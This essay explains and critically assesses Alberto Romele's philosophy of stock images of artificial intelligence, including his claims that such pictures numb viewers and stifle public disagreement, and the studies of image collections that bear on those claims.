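# Alberto Romele on stock images and the visual imaginaries of AI

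## What does Alberto Romele study, and why does he treat pictures of AI as part of AI?

Alberto Romele is a philosopher of technology who teaches digital communication at Sorbonne Nouvelle University in Paris. Much of his recent work concerns the pictures that universities, publishers, newspapers and public bodies use to illustrate artificial intelligence, such as glowing blue brains, white robots, and a human finger reaching towards a mechanical one. Most are stock images, ready-made pictures licensed for a fee by agencies such as Getty Images or Shutterstock. In his view, these pictures feed the hopes and fears that surround AI, which help determine what people build, what they pay for and how they use it. He therefore thinks that a full account of AI has to include its pictures, and that engineers and humanities scholars, who have tended to dismiss them as fantasy, are mistaken.

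He came to the subject from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. According to the profile *Alberto Romele* from CEPS, a research centre at the University of Minho in Portugal, he took his doctorate at Verona and held postdoctoral posts at Porto and at the Fonds Ricoeur in Paris, which keeps the archive of the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. He later taught at the University of Burgundy and the Catholic University of Lille.

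His first book on digital technology, *Digital Hermeneutics*, draws heavily on Ricoeur. In it, Romele (2019) argued that the boundary between the real and the virtual has become more porous but still exists. He also argued that digital machines have a sort of imagination, "emagination", in which algorithms rearrange the contents of databases. In a review of the book, *Alberto Romele, Digital Hermeneutics*, D’Alessandris (2020) traced the argument to Ricoeur's account of imitation, in which imitating something always means recombining its elements, not just mirroring it. One of the book's examples is Facebook's Year in Review, which arranges a user's scattered posts into a story. Romele's later work on AI is about depictions of the machine, but it applies much the same idea, that a representation affects what it represents.

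In a 2022 article, Romele made the pictures themselves his main subject and called them a blind spot in AI ethics. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' publications, lists the article in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. His next book, *Digital Habitus*, came out in hardback in July 2023 with a 2024 copyright date, and Alexei Grinbaum reviewed it in the journal *Techné*.

Romele and the Turin philosopher Graziano Lingua led a project called "Images of Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Science Communication", which the University of Turin funded with 150,000 euros from 19 December 2022 to 19 December 2024. Rémy Demichelis and Alessandra Scotti contributed, and Sorbonne Nouvelle was the partner institution. The group combined philosophical analysis with methods from science and technology studies and from semiotics, the study of signs. It produced books and articles,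 a seminar on image banks, and a conference in Paris in October 2024 on the ethics of AI images, from stock pictures to generated ones.

### The trade in stock images

Stock photography has long been mocked online for clichés such as women laughing alone with salad. Agencies hope to license each picture many times, so it has to suit many buyers, and clichés do that best. The clichés used for AI are more extravagant. In *AnAEsthetics*, an undated talk abstract, Romele listed what a web search for "artificial intelligence" brings up: unreal holographic interfaces, luminous balls of energy, brains that are half flesh and half circuit, code drifting through space, and hundreds of human-and-robot versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*.

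In December 2021 Romele searched the stock agency Getty Images for "Artificial Intelligence" and got 27,901 results. AI pictures also come from other sources, such as DeviantArt, a social network where people post their own art and sometimes let others download it free. But Romele argues that stock images stay among the first results of any search because agencies exist to sell them. Many public institutions and companies also have contracts with an agency, so their communications staff routinely use its catalogue.

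The results appear on laboratory homepages, conference posters and book covers, including those of books critical of AI. Romele (2023), in *Depolarizzazioni*, gave an example from the magazine of the Bruno Kessler Foundation, an Italian research institute. On 21 September 2022, its homepage carried an article about AI for banks, illustrated with a blue screen made of pixels, each containing a currency symbol, and a stylised bank emerging on the right.

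Cave and Dihal took such pictures seriously before Romele did. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), they argued that robots, voice assistants, films and stock images mostly present AI as white in colour, ethnicity or both. They searched Google for images through the Tor browser so that their search histories and locations would not affect the results. Some of the top pictures for "artificial intelligence" were too abstract to show any race. Among those with humanlike figures, whiteness predominated. The human hands belonged to White people, and the robots were made of white material.

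Cave and Dihal support their claim that people see white plastic robots as racially White with experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who recoloured photographs of a humanoid robot to match the skin tones of Black and White people in stock images. Across the experiments, between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race that its colouring suggested, while 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". This is decent evidence that people can read race into a machine when asked to in a questionnaire, but weaker evidence about what they notice while scrolling past a picture.

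Mostly White societies make the pictures, but Cave and Dihal also think English-speaking Western culture associates intelligence, professionalism and power with White people, so that someone who imagines an intelligent machine imagines a White one. They add that a White robot servant allows a fantasy of a life of ease without any people of colour. Romele cites their work as an early example of the kind of ethics he wants. Their remarks on search engines also support his argument. Google ranks a page partly by how many other sites link to it, so a picture near the top is already widespread, and its position spreads it further.

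### From utopia to working machine

Romele connects pictures of AI to AI itself through the idea of a technological imaginary, the shared expectations, hopes and fears that surround a technology and influence how people develop and use it. He needs this idea because a poor illustration of something, such as a volcano, doesn't necessarily change the thing itself.

The idea goes back to Ricoeur's writing on ideology and utopia. For Ricoeur, ideology works to maintain a social order and utopia works to disrupt it. He held that people only ever encounter social reality through symbols, so he did not treat either as a departure from reality. He saw them as two poles of a "social imaginary", which is part of how a society exists at all. The French sociologist Patrice Flichy applied this scheme to technology. In his account, people who develop and adopt a new device also act within an imaginary.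 Over time it moves from the utopian pole towards the ideological one, so a vision of disrupting the existing order ends up supporting an established system.

Romele also concludes that imaginaries are among a technology's conditions of possibility, the things that must be in place for it to exist and work as it does. He argues that a technology has a symbolic side from the moment engineers conceive it, so society does not add meaning later to a neutral object. This symbolic side is nearly invisible, but it leaves traces, which Romele compares to animal tracks in snow. Some of the traces are in people's heads, and it takes a behavioural psychologist to read them. Others are fixed in documents, monuments, books, films and stock images.

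He has since named these traces "sociotechnical micro-narratives". Fondazione Bassetti's *Immagini e immaginari dell’intelligenza artificiale*, a summary of one of his talks, defines them as any text or image, even a fragment, that crystallises a belief or expectation about a new technology. Romele uses the term to distinguish his approach from that of Sheila Jasanoff, the best-known theorist of sociotechnical imaginaries, who in his reading concentrates on official documents and on visions that institutions have already stabilised. He wants to include the unstable visions that artists and small communities produce, and to give fear as much attention as desire.

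Romele studies writing about AI as well as pictures of it. In one study, he examined how 117 articles from eight large European newspapers used the phrase "ethics of artificial intelligence". Institutions mostly meant rules by it, companies meant problems that technology could fix, and researchers used it to criticise companies. According to Fondazione Bassetti, he concluded that a struggle over the phrase is under way, and that whoever wins will be able to define what counts as ethically acceptable AI.

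### An answer to Heidegger

Romele's use of "condition of possibility", an old philosophical expression, sets him against two camps in his own field. One descends from Martin Heidegger, who held in the 1950s that the essence of technology is nothing technological. On this view, a power station, a lighter and a jug all make nature appear as something at our disposal. Romele likens this to a supermarket, where the goods are sorted on the shelves and the shopper only has to fill the trolley. He finds the insight powerful, especially in an age of climate emergency, but far too coarse. Putting a power station and a jug under one concept is like using only "living thing" to describe a human being, a hippopotamus and an oak.

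The other camp reacted against this. Over roughly the past two decades, many philosophers of technology have made what they call an "empirical turn". They accuse Heidegger and his successors of determinism, pessimism and ignorance of how actual machines work, and they go into laboratories and workshops to study particular devices. Romele sympathises, though he does not think a philosopher of technology must also be an engineer, any more than a philosopher of religion must be a priest. But he complains that the empirical philosophers looked so closely at the devices that they stopped asking what surrounds them.

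In *Technological Capital*, Romele (2020) slightly changes Heidegger's sentence, writing that "the essence of technology is not totally technological". He accepts that the hardware matters, but he replaces Heidegger's single essence with many conditions of different kinds. A mobile phone, for example, would not be what it is without contracts with phone companies, or without other phones, cables, antennas, satellites and mines for rare metals. It also depends on habits, such as the Italian habit of talking on the phone in trains. Mapping all the conditions of even one technology would take a large team. Romele works on the social and cultural ones because they best explain why two groups use the same device in quite different ways.

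Romele (2024) has since used this argument to criticise postphenomenology, the school that studies how individual artefacts mediate between people and the world. He accuses it of "material idealism" because it claims to attend to things themselves but leaves out the symbolic and social mediations that shape how those things appear.

A serious objection is that language and images themselves depend on technical means such as writing, print and screens, so technology may condition the imaginary before the imaginary can condition technology. Romele addressed this in a 2022 reply to Pieter Lemmens, a philosopher who draws on the French thinker Bernard Stiegler. According to PhilPeople's summary of the reply, technology is one of many conditions of the imaginary. This seems enough for Romele's purposes, since he describes the relation between the two as a circle, so neither has to come first.

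### Habitus, or why people believe in AI

To explain how beliefs come to be so widely shared, Romele turns to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of habitus, the dispositions that people acquire from their social surroundings and that shape what they do, want and find beautiful, mostly without their noticing. In *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, Romele and Rodighiero (2020) trace the concept back to Aristotle, who saw virtue as a settled character acquired through practice. Aquinas made this a theological notion. The art historian Erwin Panofsky then used "mental habit" to connect Gothic architecture with medieval philosophy. Bourdieu, who translated Panofsky's book into French in 1967, tied the idea to social class, using it to explain why members of the same class tend to have similar tastes and make similar decisions.

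Romele (2024), in *Digital Habitus*, builds three theses on this concept. One is that systems that run on big data and learning algorithms produce habitus as well as reflecting it. They sort individuals into categories and trends, then present the result to them as if it were personal, which Romele and Rodighiero call "personalization without personality". To support this, they compared ways of visualising data and found that charts from machine learning look more like the statistical maps Bourdieu drew of social groups than like diagrams of networks. They reason that an algorithm's outputs can give at least a hint of what goes on inside it. The likeness is suggestive, but two charts can look alike for reasons that have little to do with how a system treats people.

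The thesis most relevant to the pictures is that people also influence the machines. According to the publisher's description of *Digital Habitus*, the effectiveness of these systems depends only partly on how well they classify the social world, and partly on what people expect, hope and fear from them. These expectations form a cultural habitus, a whole picture of the world that leads people to believe in AI. The remaining thesis applies habitus to the empirical turn, whose followers have deprived themselves of the means to study such expectations and beliefs.

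So AI "works" partly because people believe that it works. This claim is plausible if it is about whether AI gets adopted. Belief can affect whether a hospital buys a program that detects tumours, whether a doctor follows its advice and whether a ministry funds the next one, and a technology that nobody buys, trusts or funds is unlikely to be widely used. But belief does not help the program detect more tumours. The claim also leaves open how much of the belief comes from pictures rather than from films, news reports or using the product.

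In *Technological Capital*, Romele names three risks of bringing Bourdieu into the philosophy of technology, as he does himself: transparency, determinism and absolutism. The first is the problem he sees in other Bourdieu-inspired research, which he thinks treats digital devices only as reflections of class differences and so overlooks the devices themselves.

### A third area of AI ethics

If imaginaries are part of AI, then an ethics of AI that ignores them is incomplete. Philosophers commonly divide the field into two parts. In the first, they treat AI systems as subjects and ask how to build ethical principles into them. In the second, they treat AI systems as objects, or tools, and ask what principles should guide the people who make and use them. Romele proposes a third part, on AI as something people imagine and communicate. He found nothing on this subject when he looked through the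 881-page *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*.

A sceptic could answer that pictures of AI belong to the ethics of science communication, which already covers vaccines and particle physics, so AI ethics needs no new branch for them. The sceptic is assuming that people first develop AI techniques and then communicate them. Romele's reply depends entirely on the argument about conditions of possibility. If communication helps to form the expectations under which people develop and adopt AI, then AI is not so neatly separate from its communication. Anyone who rejects that premise can leave the pictures to the ethics of science communication and still agree that many of them are bad.

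Romele counts public decision-makers, as well as the general public, among the non-experts who see these images. These officials may have to choose how to spend research money and where to introduce AI systems, and they too encounter AI through illustrated reports, websites and brochures. On his account, the images help maintain a general atmosphere of trust in AI that affects officials as well as the public.

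## Why does he think inaccuracy is not the main fault of these images?

Romele (2022), in *Images of Artificial Intelligence*, objects to stock images of AI mainly on political grounds. He thinks they keep the public at a distance from AI and discourage people from arguing about it. He agrees that images such as a glowing blue brain inside a computer are false, but he thinks the falsehood is too obvious to be the real problem. AI is also hard to depict accurately at all, so requiring accuracy would leave few images to use.

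### Two pictures from AI ethics

Romele gathered more than a hundred pictures on an Instagram account called ugly.ai, and chose two from AI ethics itself as his worked examples. One is the cover of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, in which he had found nothing about communication. The cover picture, by the Moldovan illustrator Fiodora Chiosea, comes from iStock, an agency that Getty Images owns. It shows an androgynous face made of floating particles that turn into a circuit board.

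Romele looks at the picture's colour, direction and subject. The cover is mostly blue and white. He follows the historian Michel Pastoureau, who concluded that blue is the world's favourite colour because it is weak. It shocks nobody, and it is calming, distant and even anaesthetic. Romele thinks it is no coincidence that the UN, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the European Commission all use it.

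He ran a reverse image search and found that the cover is a mirror image of Chiosea's original, which has the circuit board on the left and the face on the right. Western readers are used to time running from left to right, so the original suggests a machine becoming almost human, while the cover suggests a human dissolving into a machine.

A designer may have flipped the picture only to suit the layout. An anonymous reviewer of the article objected that, on some theories of interpretation, the author's intention is what matters. Romele replied by citing Gadamer and Ricoeur, for whom a text or image becomes independent of its maker once it is finished. But then its meaning depends on its viewers, and it isn't obvious that many of them read a book cover from left to right like a sentence. In a talk summarised by Fondazione Bassetti, Romele asked more simply what understanding of AI anyone,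 expert or not, could get from the cover.

His other example comes from Futurium, a European Commission website where citizens could download the guidelines for trustworthy AI, first published in April 2019. The Thai illustrator Kittipong Jirasukhanont placed a human hand on the left and a robot hand on the right, after Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. The picture is blue again, and from left to right it runs from a human past to a robotic future. For Romele, the allusion surrounds AI with an aura of transcendence, as if it came from God rather than fallible people. The robot is on the right, where Michelangelo put God, so the machine may even be the god. Romele softens this reading because the robot's fingertip glows like E.T.'s in Spielberg's film and a transparent touch screen hangs between the hands, which suggests a meeting between two conscious beings.

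Romele is less gentle in *Depolarizzazioni*. He recalls that E.T.'s finger revived dead plants, much as Jesus raised the dead, and complains that the European institutions promote trustworthy AI with a picture that betrays the trust of citizens and officials.

### The test of accuracy

Romele judges the two pictures using questions from Dahlstrom and Ho's *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science* (2012). Dahlstrom and Ho define narrative as communication that describes the experiences of particular characters over time, usually in words. They mention that some scholars have also found narrative properties in photographs, and Romele applies their questions to images on that basis.

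They ask communicators to consider three things:

- whether the purpose of the narrative is to help people understand or to persuade them
- how accurate it has to be, and which parts can be looser
- whether to use narrative at all, since an audience may not accept it from a scientist, while others in the debate will probably use it anyway

The pictures do badly when judged by their purpose. A face made of particles explains nothing about how a program learns from data, so its aim can hardly be comprehension, which leaves persuasion. Dahlstrom and Ho don't rule out persuasion, but they ask whether it is ethical to use a technique that works only while it stays hidden, since a story persuades people much less once they notice its purpose. They also find persuasion easier to justify when everyone wants the same thing, such as to escape a tornado, than when values conflict, as they do over abortion.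 Many disputes about AI also involve conflicting values, so by this standard persuasion is harder to justify there.

The pictures do worse on accuracy. Romele points out that no human head has ever turned into digital particles, and that anyone who has visited a laboratory for artificial limbs knows that real robotic hands look very different. People's touch screens don't look like the transparent one in the pictures either. The pictures exaggerate how much progress had been made. The strictest conclusion would be not to illustrate AI at all.

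He calls the view behind this test referentialism, which holds that an image of a technology is good to the extent that it is faithful to the technology. He compares it to kenosis, the theological term for Christ's emptying of himself to become human, because a good narrative is supposed to empty itself to make room for the science. Writers on the ethics of science communication praise humility, honesty and transparency. By that standard, the pictures are unethical because they are arrogant and overconfident.

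Romele isn't quite fair to Dahlstrom and Ho, who are more relaxed about accuracy than he suggests. They are happy for a writer to explain how grain becomes ethanol by having yeast wait for the right temperature to eat its lunch of sugar. They think a story about a made-up character living with higher seas could give a more accurate idea of climate change than a true story about a scientist. They also warn that scientists who refuse to use narrative may be capitulating to those who do, though Romele says they treat it as an unpleasant stratagem.

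More importantly, they describe a public engagement model of science communication, in which controversy is a necessary part of democracy and communicators should help people debate. This is close to what Romele wants, but he sets it aside because he thinks that even in this model narrative only serves science. A critic could still use the model to condemn the pictures for discouraging debate, without drawing on French philosophy.

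Romele also concedes that scholars of scientific images gave up naive referentialism long ago. He cites Bruno Latour's motto about such images, "the more manipulations, the better". But he says most of these scholars still treat reference to the things themselves as the main issue, even when they give a complicated account of it.

### Three ways to depict AI

Romele distinguishes three levels at which an institution could look for an accurate picture of AI. The most literal picture shows the algorithm, as a decision tree, a network of artificial neurons, or some code. In *Depolarizzazioni*, Romele objects that non-experts can't understand such a picture and will at most find it fascinating. He also says that thinking a picture of code shows AI is a bit like thinking a picture of a brain gives access to intelligence. A picture of the algorithm also leaves out AI as a social and cultural fact.

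The institution could instead show a device that contains the algorithm, such as a drone, a phone or a mechanical arm, perhaps at work on a farm or in a hospital. But then the AI is hidden inside the device, and the viewer can't tell whether it is there at all. Illustrators also tend to make the device more striking by choosing a humanoid robot, adding shapes that rise out of the phone's screen, or putting a sunset behind it.

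With these additions, they already depict the expectations around AI. The dissolving face and the two hands are examples. They refer less to the technology than to what engineers, companies or viewers hope for or fear from it, so a referentialist ranks them last.

Romele ranks none of the three above the others. Each is unsatisfying in its own way but meets a need that the others can't. He doesn't expect the fanciful pictures to disappear as AI becomes more normal, and he sees the same difficulty with cloud computing, quantum computing and nanotechnology.

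The argument works well against someone who wants to see "the thing itself", since AI can't be seen that way. It is weaker against a moderate referentialist, who accepts that every picture leaves something out and asks only that it not mislead. A photograph of a drone is incomplete, but it doesn't make machine learning look like a gift from God. Even if all three levels are unsatisfying, they may not be equally so.

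### Police and politics

Romele says that advising institutions to choose their pictures more carefully would already be a good result. But he goes further, drawing on Jacques Rancière, a French philosopher of politics and art, to argue that the pictures are "unpolitical".

Rancière's basic idea is the distribution of the sensible, the order that settles what people in a society can see and say, and who is entitled to do so. "Sensible" here means open to the senses. In *The Emancipated Spectator*, Rancière (2009) gives the theatre as an example. Critics have long assumed that the audience is passive and ignorant while the people on stage act. He answers that watching isn't inherently passive, and that the critics have divided people in advance into those who have a capacity and those who lack it. In a review of the book, Applegate quotes a passage in which Rancière describes this sort of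 order as a fit between people's occupations and the capacities for feeling, speaking and doing that supposedly go with them, and social emancipation means breaking that fit.

Rancière calls such an order "police", meaning the arrangement that gives everyone a place and under which some people's speech counts as discourse and other people's as noise. He keeps the word "politics" for whatever breaks with this arrangement, so much of what goes on in a parliament may not count as politics in his sense. Politics happens, for example, when people whose complaints used to pass for noise make others hear them as an argument.

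Politics in this sense involves disagreement, which Rancière defines as a conflict between two people who both say "white" but understand different things by it, rather than between one who says "white" and one who says "black". More information won't remove such a conflict, because it isn't a matter of ignorance or misunderstanding. For example, a minister and a man whom a camera has wrongly identified as a thief might both demand "security". Explaining the camera to the man would not settle their disagreement.

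Romele calls the pictures unpolitical in Rancière's sense because they help to keep things as they are. He still thinks they are political in the ordinary sense, since they help to determine who has a say about AI.

### From screens to anaesthetics

The scholar Maria Gigante has called the pictures in popular science "portal images" because they introduce people to a subject. Romele calls stock pictures of AI "screen images", using an older sense of "screen" as something that divides, covers or shelters. A person can look at thousands of them without having to think critically about AI. They therefore mark a gap between insiders who know what AI is and outsiders who are shown pictures such as glowing brains.

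He also claims that the more of these pictures non-experts see, the less sensitive they become to the most urgent issues AI raises, and the more resigned they feel. He calls this "anaesthetics", a pun on "aesthetics", which comes from the Greek for perception. This is also why he emphasizes the color blue.

Romele thinks the pictures also stifle disagreement. He thinks stock images could be public arenas where people with different hopes and fears try to cope with a technology they can't inspect. At present, the images mostly promote a consensus about what to hope and what to fear.

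He illustrates this with two searches on Getty Images from December 2020, both set to "most popular" and "creative". For "facial recognition AND Artificial Intelligence", the top result was a picture called "Businessman using face recognition outdoor". Facial recognition is one of the most disputed uses of AI, but Romele found nothing alarming in the picture, which suggested progress, quiet and security. For "war AND Artificial Intelligence", the top result showed two robots and a drone in what looked like the aftermath of an apocalypse. The picture was red instead of blue, and one of the robots resembled the villainous ED-209 from *RoboCop*. He sees the picture as a caricature of pessimism that doesn't address the issue of AI in war.

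A cheerful blue picture is for AI and a frightening red one is against it, but neither gives a viewer any reason to ask what "AI" means or who decides where to use it. In Rancière's terms, they are like one person who says white and another who says black, which he does not count as a disagreement.

The searches are good illustrations but weak evidence, since he discusses only the top result from each. The "creative" setting also leaves out Getty's editorial photographs, which would be more likely to include a picture of people protesting against facial recognition.

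At the end of the article, Romele extends the complaint to AI ethics as a whole. The field has long sought consensus on universal principles such as transparency and trustworthiness, although people disagree about these principles as soon as they have to apply them. For Rancière, consensus is the disappearance of politics, because it takes for granted which parties exist and whose arguments count. Romele suspects that some efforts to include marginalised groups in AI innovation anaesthetise the disagreement these groups might otherwise show. He would prefer an ethics that treats disagreement as a resource. This is a useful warning about token consultation, but he doesn't say how to tell genuine inclusion from the kind that suppresses disagreement. Without a way to tell, it is hard to see how an institution could avoid silencing these groups, whether it includes them or not.

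### Does context matter, and do the pictures numb anyone?

One might object that people rarely see a picture by itself, and that a bad picture may do no harm when it comes with a serious text, as the face on the *Handbook* does. Romele replies first that people often do see pictures without their context, as when they scroll through a news feed without reading the article or even the title. His second reply is that a picture can have enough "force" to anaesthetise the context as well. The first reply is convincing for news sites, but less so for an academic handbook, whose readers have mostly gone looking for it. The second assumes the numbing effect that is in dispute.

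Rancière's book gives the objection some support. He writes that "an image never stands alone" and thinks it always belongs to a system that governs how much attention people pay to the bodies in it. He discusses Kevin Carter's photograph of a starving girl in Sudan with a vulture behind her, which won a Pulitzer Prize but also provoked a campaign of indignation against Carter. The Chilean artist Alfredo Jaar later built a closed booth in which visitors spent eight minutes reading about Carter's life, his experience of apartheid and his suicide. The photograph appeared for an instant near the end. Rancière thinks this arrangement placed the picture in a wider history and changed how people could look at it. If a new setting can do that for a photograph, it might also affect how people see a stock image. Romele could rightly answer that laboratory homepages don't provide such a setting, but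 then much of the fault lies with how institutions use the pictures.

The book is harder to reconcile with Romele's idea of anaesthetics, his claim that repeated exposure dulls people. Rancière rejects the common opinion that a flood of images, especially images of horror, makes viewers insensitive. He thinks this opinion comes from an old contempt for the "mushy brain of the multitude". In his view, television news shows few such images and selects them carefully. Viewers mostly see rulers, experts and journalists explaining what the images mean, and this teaches them that not just anyone is capable of seeing and speaking. That fits Romele's claim about the gap between insiders and outsiders quite well.

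Rancière is also sceptical of predictions about how images will affect people. Political artists used to assume that a shocking picture would make people understand an injustice and then act against it, and he calls this link "sheer presupposition". The idea that a soothing picture leads to indifference and then resignation seems as much a presupposition.

A philosophy of politics can help a critic describe whom a picture leaves out and the assumptions behind it. But it would take surveys or experiments to establish that someone who has seen a thousand blue brains cares less about facial recognition than someone who has seen ten. If many people do feel resigned about AI, it could also be because they have little influence over the companies that build it. Romele is fairly open about these limits. He says the article has "a theoretical intent" and doesn't analyze the pictures in detail, and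 he presents his main claims as hypotheses. In *AnAEsthetics*, he says that stock images have "anesthetic" effects more than communicative ones, but he describes his analysis of a small set of them as exploratory. Still, "anaesthetic" is a word for an effect, so the theory's name implies a claim about viewers that the article can't establish.

Romele has since withdrawn part of this criticism. In *Depolarizzazioni*, which he wrote in September 2022, he looks at the more modest pictures that critics of the blue brains had encouraged, including a Getty collection from February 2020 called "AI: Visualizing the Invisible". These pictures show subjects such as two researchers at a board or an elderly woman with a smart speaker, and the AI has almost disappeared from them. He compares them to seventeenth-century Dutch painting, in which still lifes and household scenes replaced religious subjects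 after the Protestant attacks on images.

He finds these honest pictures harder to deal with. People had got used to the blue ones, recognised them as a genre and were beginning to look at them critically and with irony. In the new ones, AI is as ordinary as the coffee cup beside him as he writes. He admits that he too had been an iconoclast, and says that the fanciful pictures may, paradoxically, give people more occasions for debate. This supports his case that accuracy isn't what matters most, since here the more truthful pictures discourage argument. But it counts against anaesthetics, because people who kept seeing the same clichés were becoming more critical of them.

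## What have studies of image collections and viewers found?

Romele's boldest claims are that stock images of AI numb people and influence what they expect from it. But he and his collaborators have mostly studied pictures and newspaper articles, which are better evidence of what the images contain than of how they affect viewers.

### The ugly.ai collection

Romele collected the pictures on his Instagram account, ugly.ai, between May and December 2021. He took them from book covers, course and conference announcements, research project web pages, and other places where institutions presented or advertised work on AI. Some of these institutions had a reputation as leaders in AI research. The familiar clichés appeared repeatedly, mostly in blue.

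Romele was most interested in pictures used to illustrate AI ethics. Besides the *Handbook* cover and the European Commission's picture of two hands, he has pointed to a similar picture on the website of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on how AI and big data affect ethics and human rights.

A collection like this can show that a practice exists, even where one might expect people to know better. A hundred examples in eight months is about three a week, so the pictures can't have been very rare. But ugly.ai can't show how common they are, because Romele was looking for ugly pictures and the collection leaves out every laboratory and publisher that used a plain photograph or no picture at all. The blue is doubtful evidence for the same reason, since someone who already thinks of AI pictures as blue will probably notice the blue ones first. A researcher could measure how common the pictures are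 by recording what is on the homepage of every AI laboratory in one country. Romele doesn't claim to be exhaustive, though, and a few embarrassing examples from AI ethics are fairly good evidence that the field has a blind spot.

### Sorting a stock catalogue by computer

Romele then worked with Rodighiero on a much larger, less selective sample. They reported the results in a chapter of Giuliana and Leone's *Sémiotique du visage futur* (2023), a book on the future of the face.

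They searched Shutterstock for "Artificial Intelligence" and used Shutterscrape to download thousands of the results, which they believed represented the whole catalogue. They put the pictures into PixPlot, a tool from Yale University's digital humanities laboratory. PixPlot runs each picture through a neural network that learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network turns the picture into a long list of numbers. A second algorithm, UMAP, reduces each list to a position on a flat map and keeps pictures with similar numbers close together.

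The software divided the pictures into ten groups without explanation, so Romele and Rodighiero had to look at the groups and name them by hand, with some guesswork about how the tool worked. The names they chose were backgrounds, robots, brains, faces and profiles, laboratories and cities, line drawings, Illustrator (after the drawing program), people, fragments, and diagrams.

The list mixes subjects (robots, brains and people) with styles (line drawings and Illustrator), as one would expect from a network that compares how pictures look. A brain could end up in several of the groups, depending on how somebody drew it, so they aren't a reliable inventory of people's ideas about AI.

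Whether the sample is "representative" also depends on how Shutterscrape collected it. If it took the results in Shutterstock's ranked order, the sample would lean towards pictures that sell, and might represent what buyers see but not everything on offer. The study is still a useful corrective to ugly.ai because it shows that the catalogue contains more than robots and brains. A whole group of pictures shows people, although some of these pictures may well include holograms too.

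Romele and Rodighiero describe only the "fragments" in any detail. In these pictures, particles or pixels gather into a face or body, or scatter from it. The face is usually female or androgynous and mostly looks off to the right, which they take to be the direction of the future. In one picture it looks straight at the viewer, which they find threatening. The colours are a clinical white and blue. They think all these pictures are ambiguous because each suggests both a machine becoming almost human and a human dissolving into something digital.

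The *Handbook* cover, one of the two examples Romele chose by hand, belongs to this recognisable genre, so it is a fairer example than it might have seemed. If pictures in the genre generally suggest both transformations, it matters less that somebody had flipped this one.

### A symptom of the age?

Romele and Rodighiero draw a very broad conclusion from the fragments. In their reading, pictures of humans and machines turning into each other by way of particles imply that both consist of particles. The rest of the world may too, since the surroundings also break up in some of the pictures. They call this a "datafied" view of the world, in contrast to older views of it as a mechanism or as information, and they see the pictures as symptoms of this view.

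They take this way of reading from Panofsky, whose best-known example is a man who raises his hat to a friend. An observer first sees colours and shapes, and recognises them as a man and a hat. An observer who also knows the custom sees a greeting. A historian might also see the character of a whole period in the gesture. When Panofsky read Gothic cathedrals this way, he thought a habit of mind had spread among both the architects and the philosophers of the time, so he didn't need to show that the architects had studied the philosophers.

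Panofsky had two different things to compare, whereas Romele and Rodighiero have only one agency's pictures. They also mention a more ordinary explanation. Shutterstock's search engine shows bestsellers near the top, so illustrators have a reason to produce more of what already sells. Romele and Rodighiero speculate that this is partly why so few themes recur among so many pictures. If they are right, dissolving faces could be common because a few of them once sold well. Both explanations may be true, but a single snapshot of one catalogue isn't enough to tell how much each contributes. It would help to know when the dissolving faces first appeared and whether they are as common where images aren't for sale.

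They also note the irony that PixPlot, which they used to sort the faces, is itself an AI system that works by breaking them into numbers, which is more or less what the pictures show.

### What newspapers mean by "ethics of AI"

Romele has also studied the language used about AI. His critical analysis of how newspapers use the phrase "ethics of artificial intelligence", published in 2024 in the journal *Interfaces numériques*, found that institutions, companies and researchers meant different things by it. This fits the paper's title, which calls the phrase a "floating signifier", a term theorists use for an expression with no settled meaning that rival groups try to fill with their own.

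The articles came from large newspapers, so the study covers a fairly elite debate, and it isn't directly about pictures. But it is relevant to Romele's complaint that pictures stifle disagreement in Rancière's sense, because companies and their academic critics seem to disagree in just that sense when they both talk about the ethics of AI. So the spread of images of blue brains hasn't ended disagreement, at least among people whom newspapers quote.

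Romele could answer that all these groups already have a recognised place in the debate. Rancière cares most about people whose speech does not yet count as speech, and they are unlikely to appear in a sample of articles about AI ethics. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a researcher would have to look for arguments that newspapers had not printed.

### Green pictures

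Other researchers have begun to use Romele's concepts. In *Everything, eco-where, AI at once?* (2026), Martinez Agudelo summarises a study that she published in French in 2025 and extends it to AI. She collected 100 images on ecology and digital technology from seven search engines: Google, Yahoo, Ecosia, Bing, Lilo, Qwant and DuckDuckGo. She sorted them by the stories they seemed to convey about nature and machines.

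Four of her five types are more or less comforting:

- plants that grow out of devices, such as a seedling on a laptop keyboard
- the Earth as a glowing ball, held in someone's hands or lit up inside a bulb
- nature on a screen, such as a forest in a phone's camera
- icons, such as green power buttons and Wi-Fi signals with leaves

The fifth type is smaller and critical, drawing attention to labour, mining or greenwashing. Martinez Agudelo thinks the comforting pictures leave out electronic waste, water and energy use, and conflicts over minerals. She finds nearly the same types in images of AI, along with green robots, mechanical trees and green falling code.

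She concludes that most of the 100 images are not necessarily "anti-ethical" but are often "anti-political". She takes the second term from a French chapter by Romele and uses it much as he uses "unpolitical", to mean that the images reinforce a divide between experts and everyone else and prevent public disagreement about the development of AI.

This gives Romele some support, because a researcher outside his project found his concept useful for a different set of pictures. It is a limited test, however, because she writes "often" without giving a count and offers no rule that a second person could use to decide whether a picture is anti-political. The corpus also covered digital technology in general, so it is weak evidence that the images prevent disagreement about AI.

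One half of the concept fits her examples better than the other. A picture of a seedling in a keyboard does make the environmental harm from computers seem less worth arguing about. It is harder to see how the picture separates experts from outsiders, since anyone can understand it as well as an engineer can. By contrast, the glowing circuits and floating code in many pictures of AI at least look like something that only specialists understand.

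Her pictures also raise a problem for Romele's claim about blue. If green pictures numb people too, blue isn't essential, and the fault might be that the pictures show a technology with no drawbacks and no opponents. Romele may be moving toward this view himself. In 2024 he and Paolo Furia published an article on stock images of cities, and its title applies the idea of anaesthesia to the landscape.

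### From contents to effects

Some claims about the influence of images are based only on descriptions of them. Martinez Agudelo concludes that images somehow dictate the boundaries of our "ecological imagination", although her 100 images contain no information about anyone's imagination. The University of Turin's page for Romele's project lists among the outcomes that images of AI "exert an anaesthetising effect" on the wider debate. The methods named on the page are well suited to describing pictures and texts, but researchers would need to study viewers to establish an effect on them.

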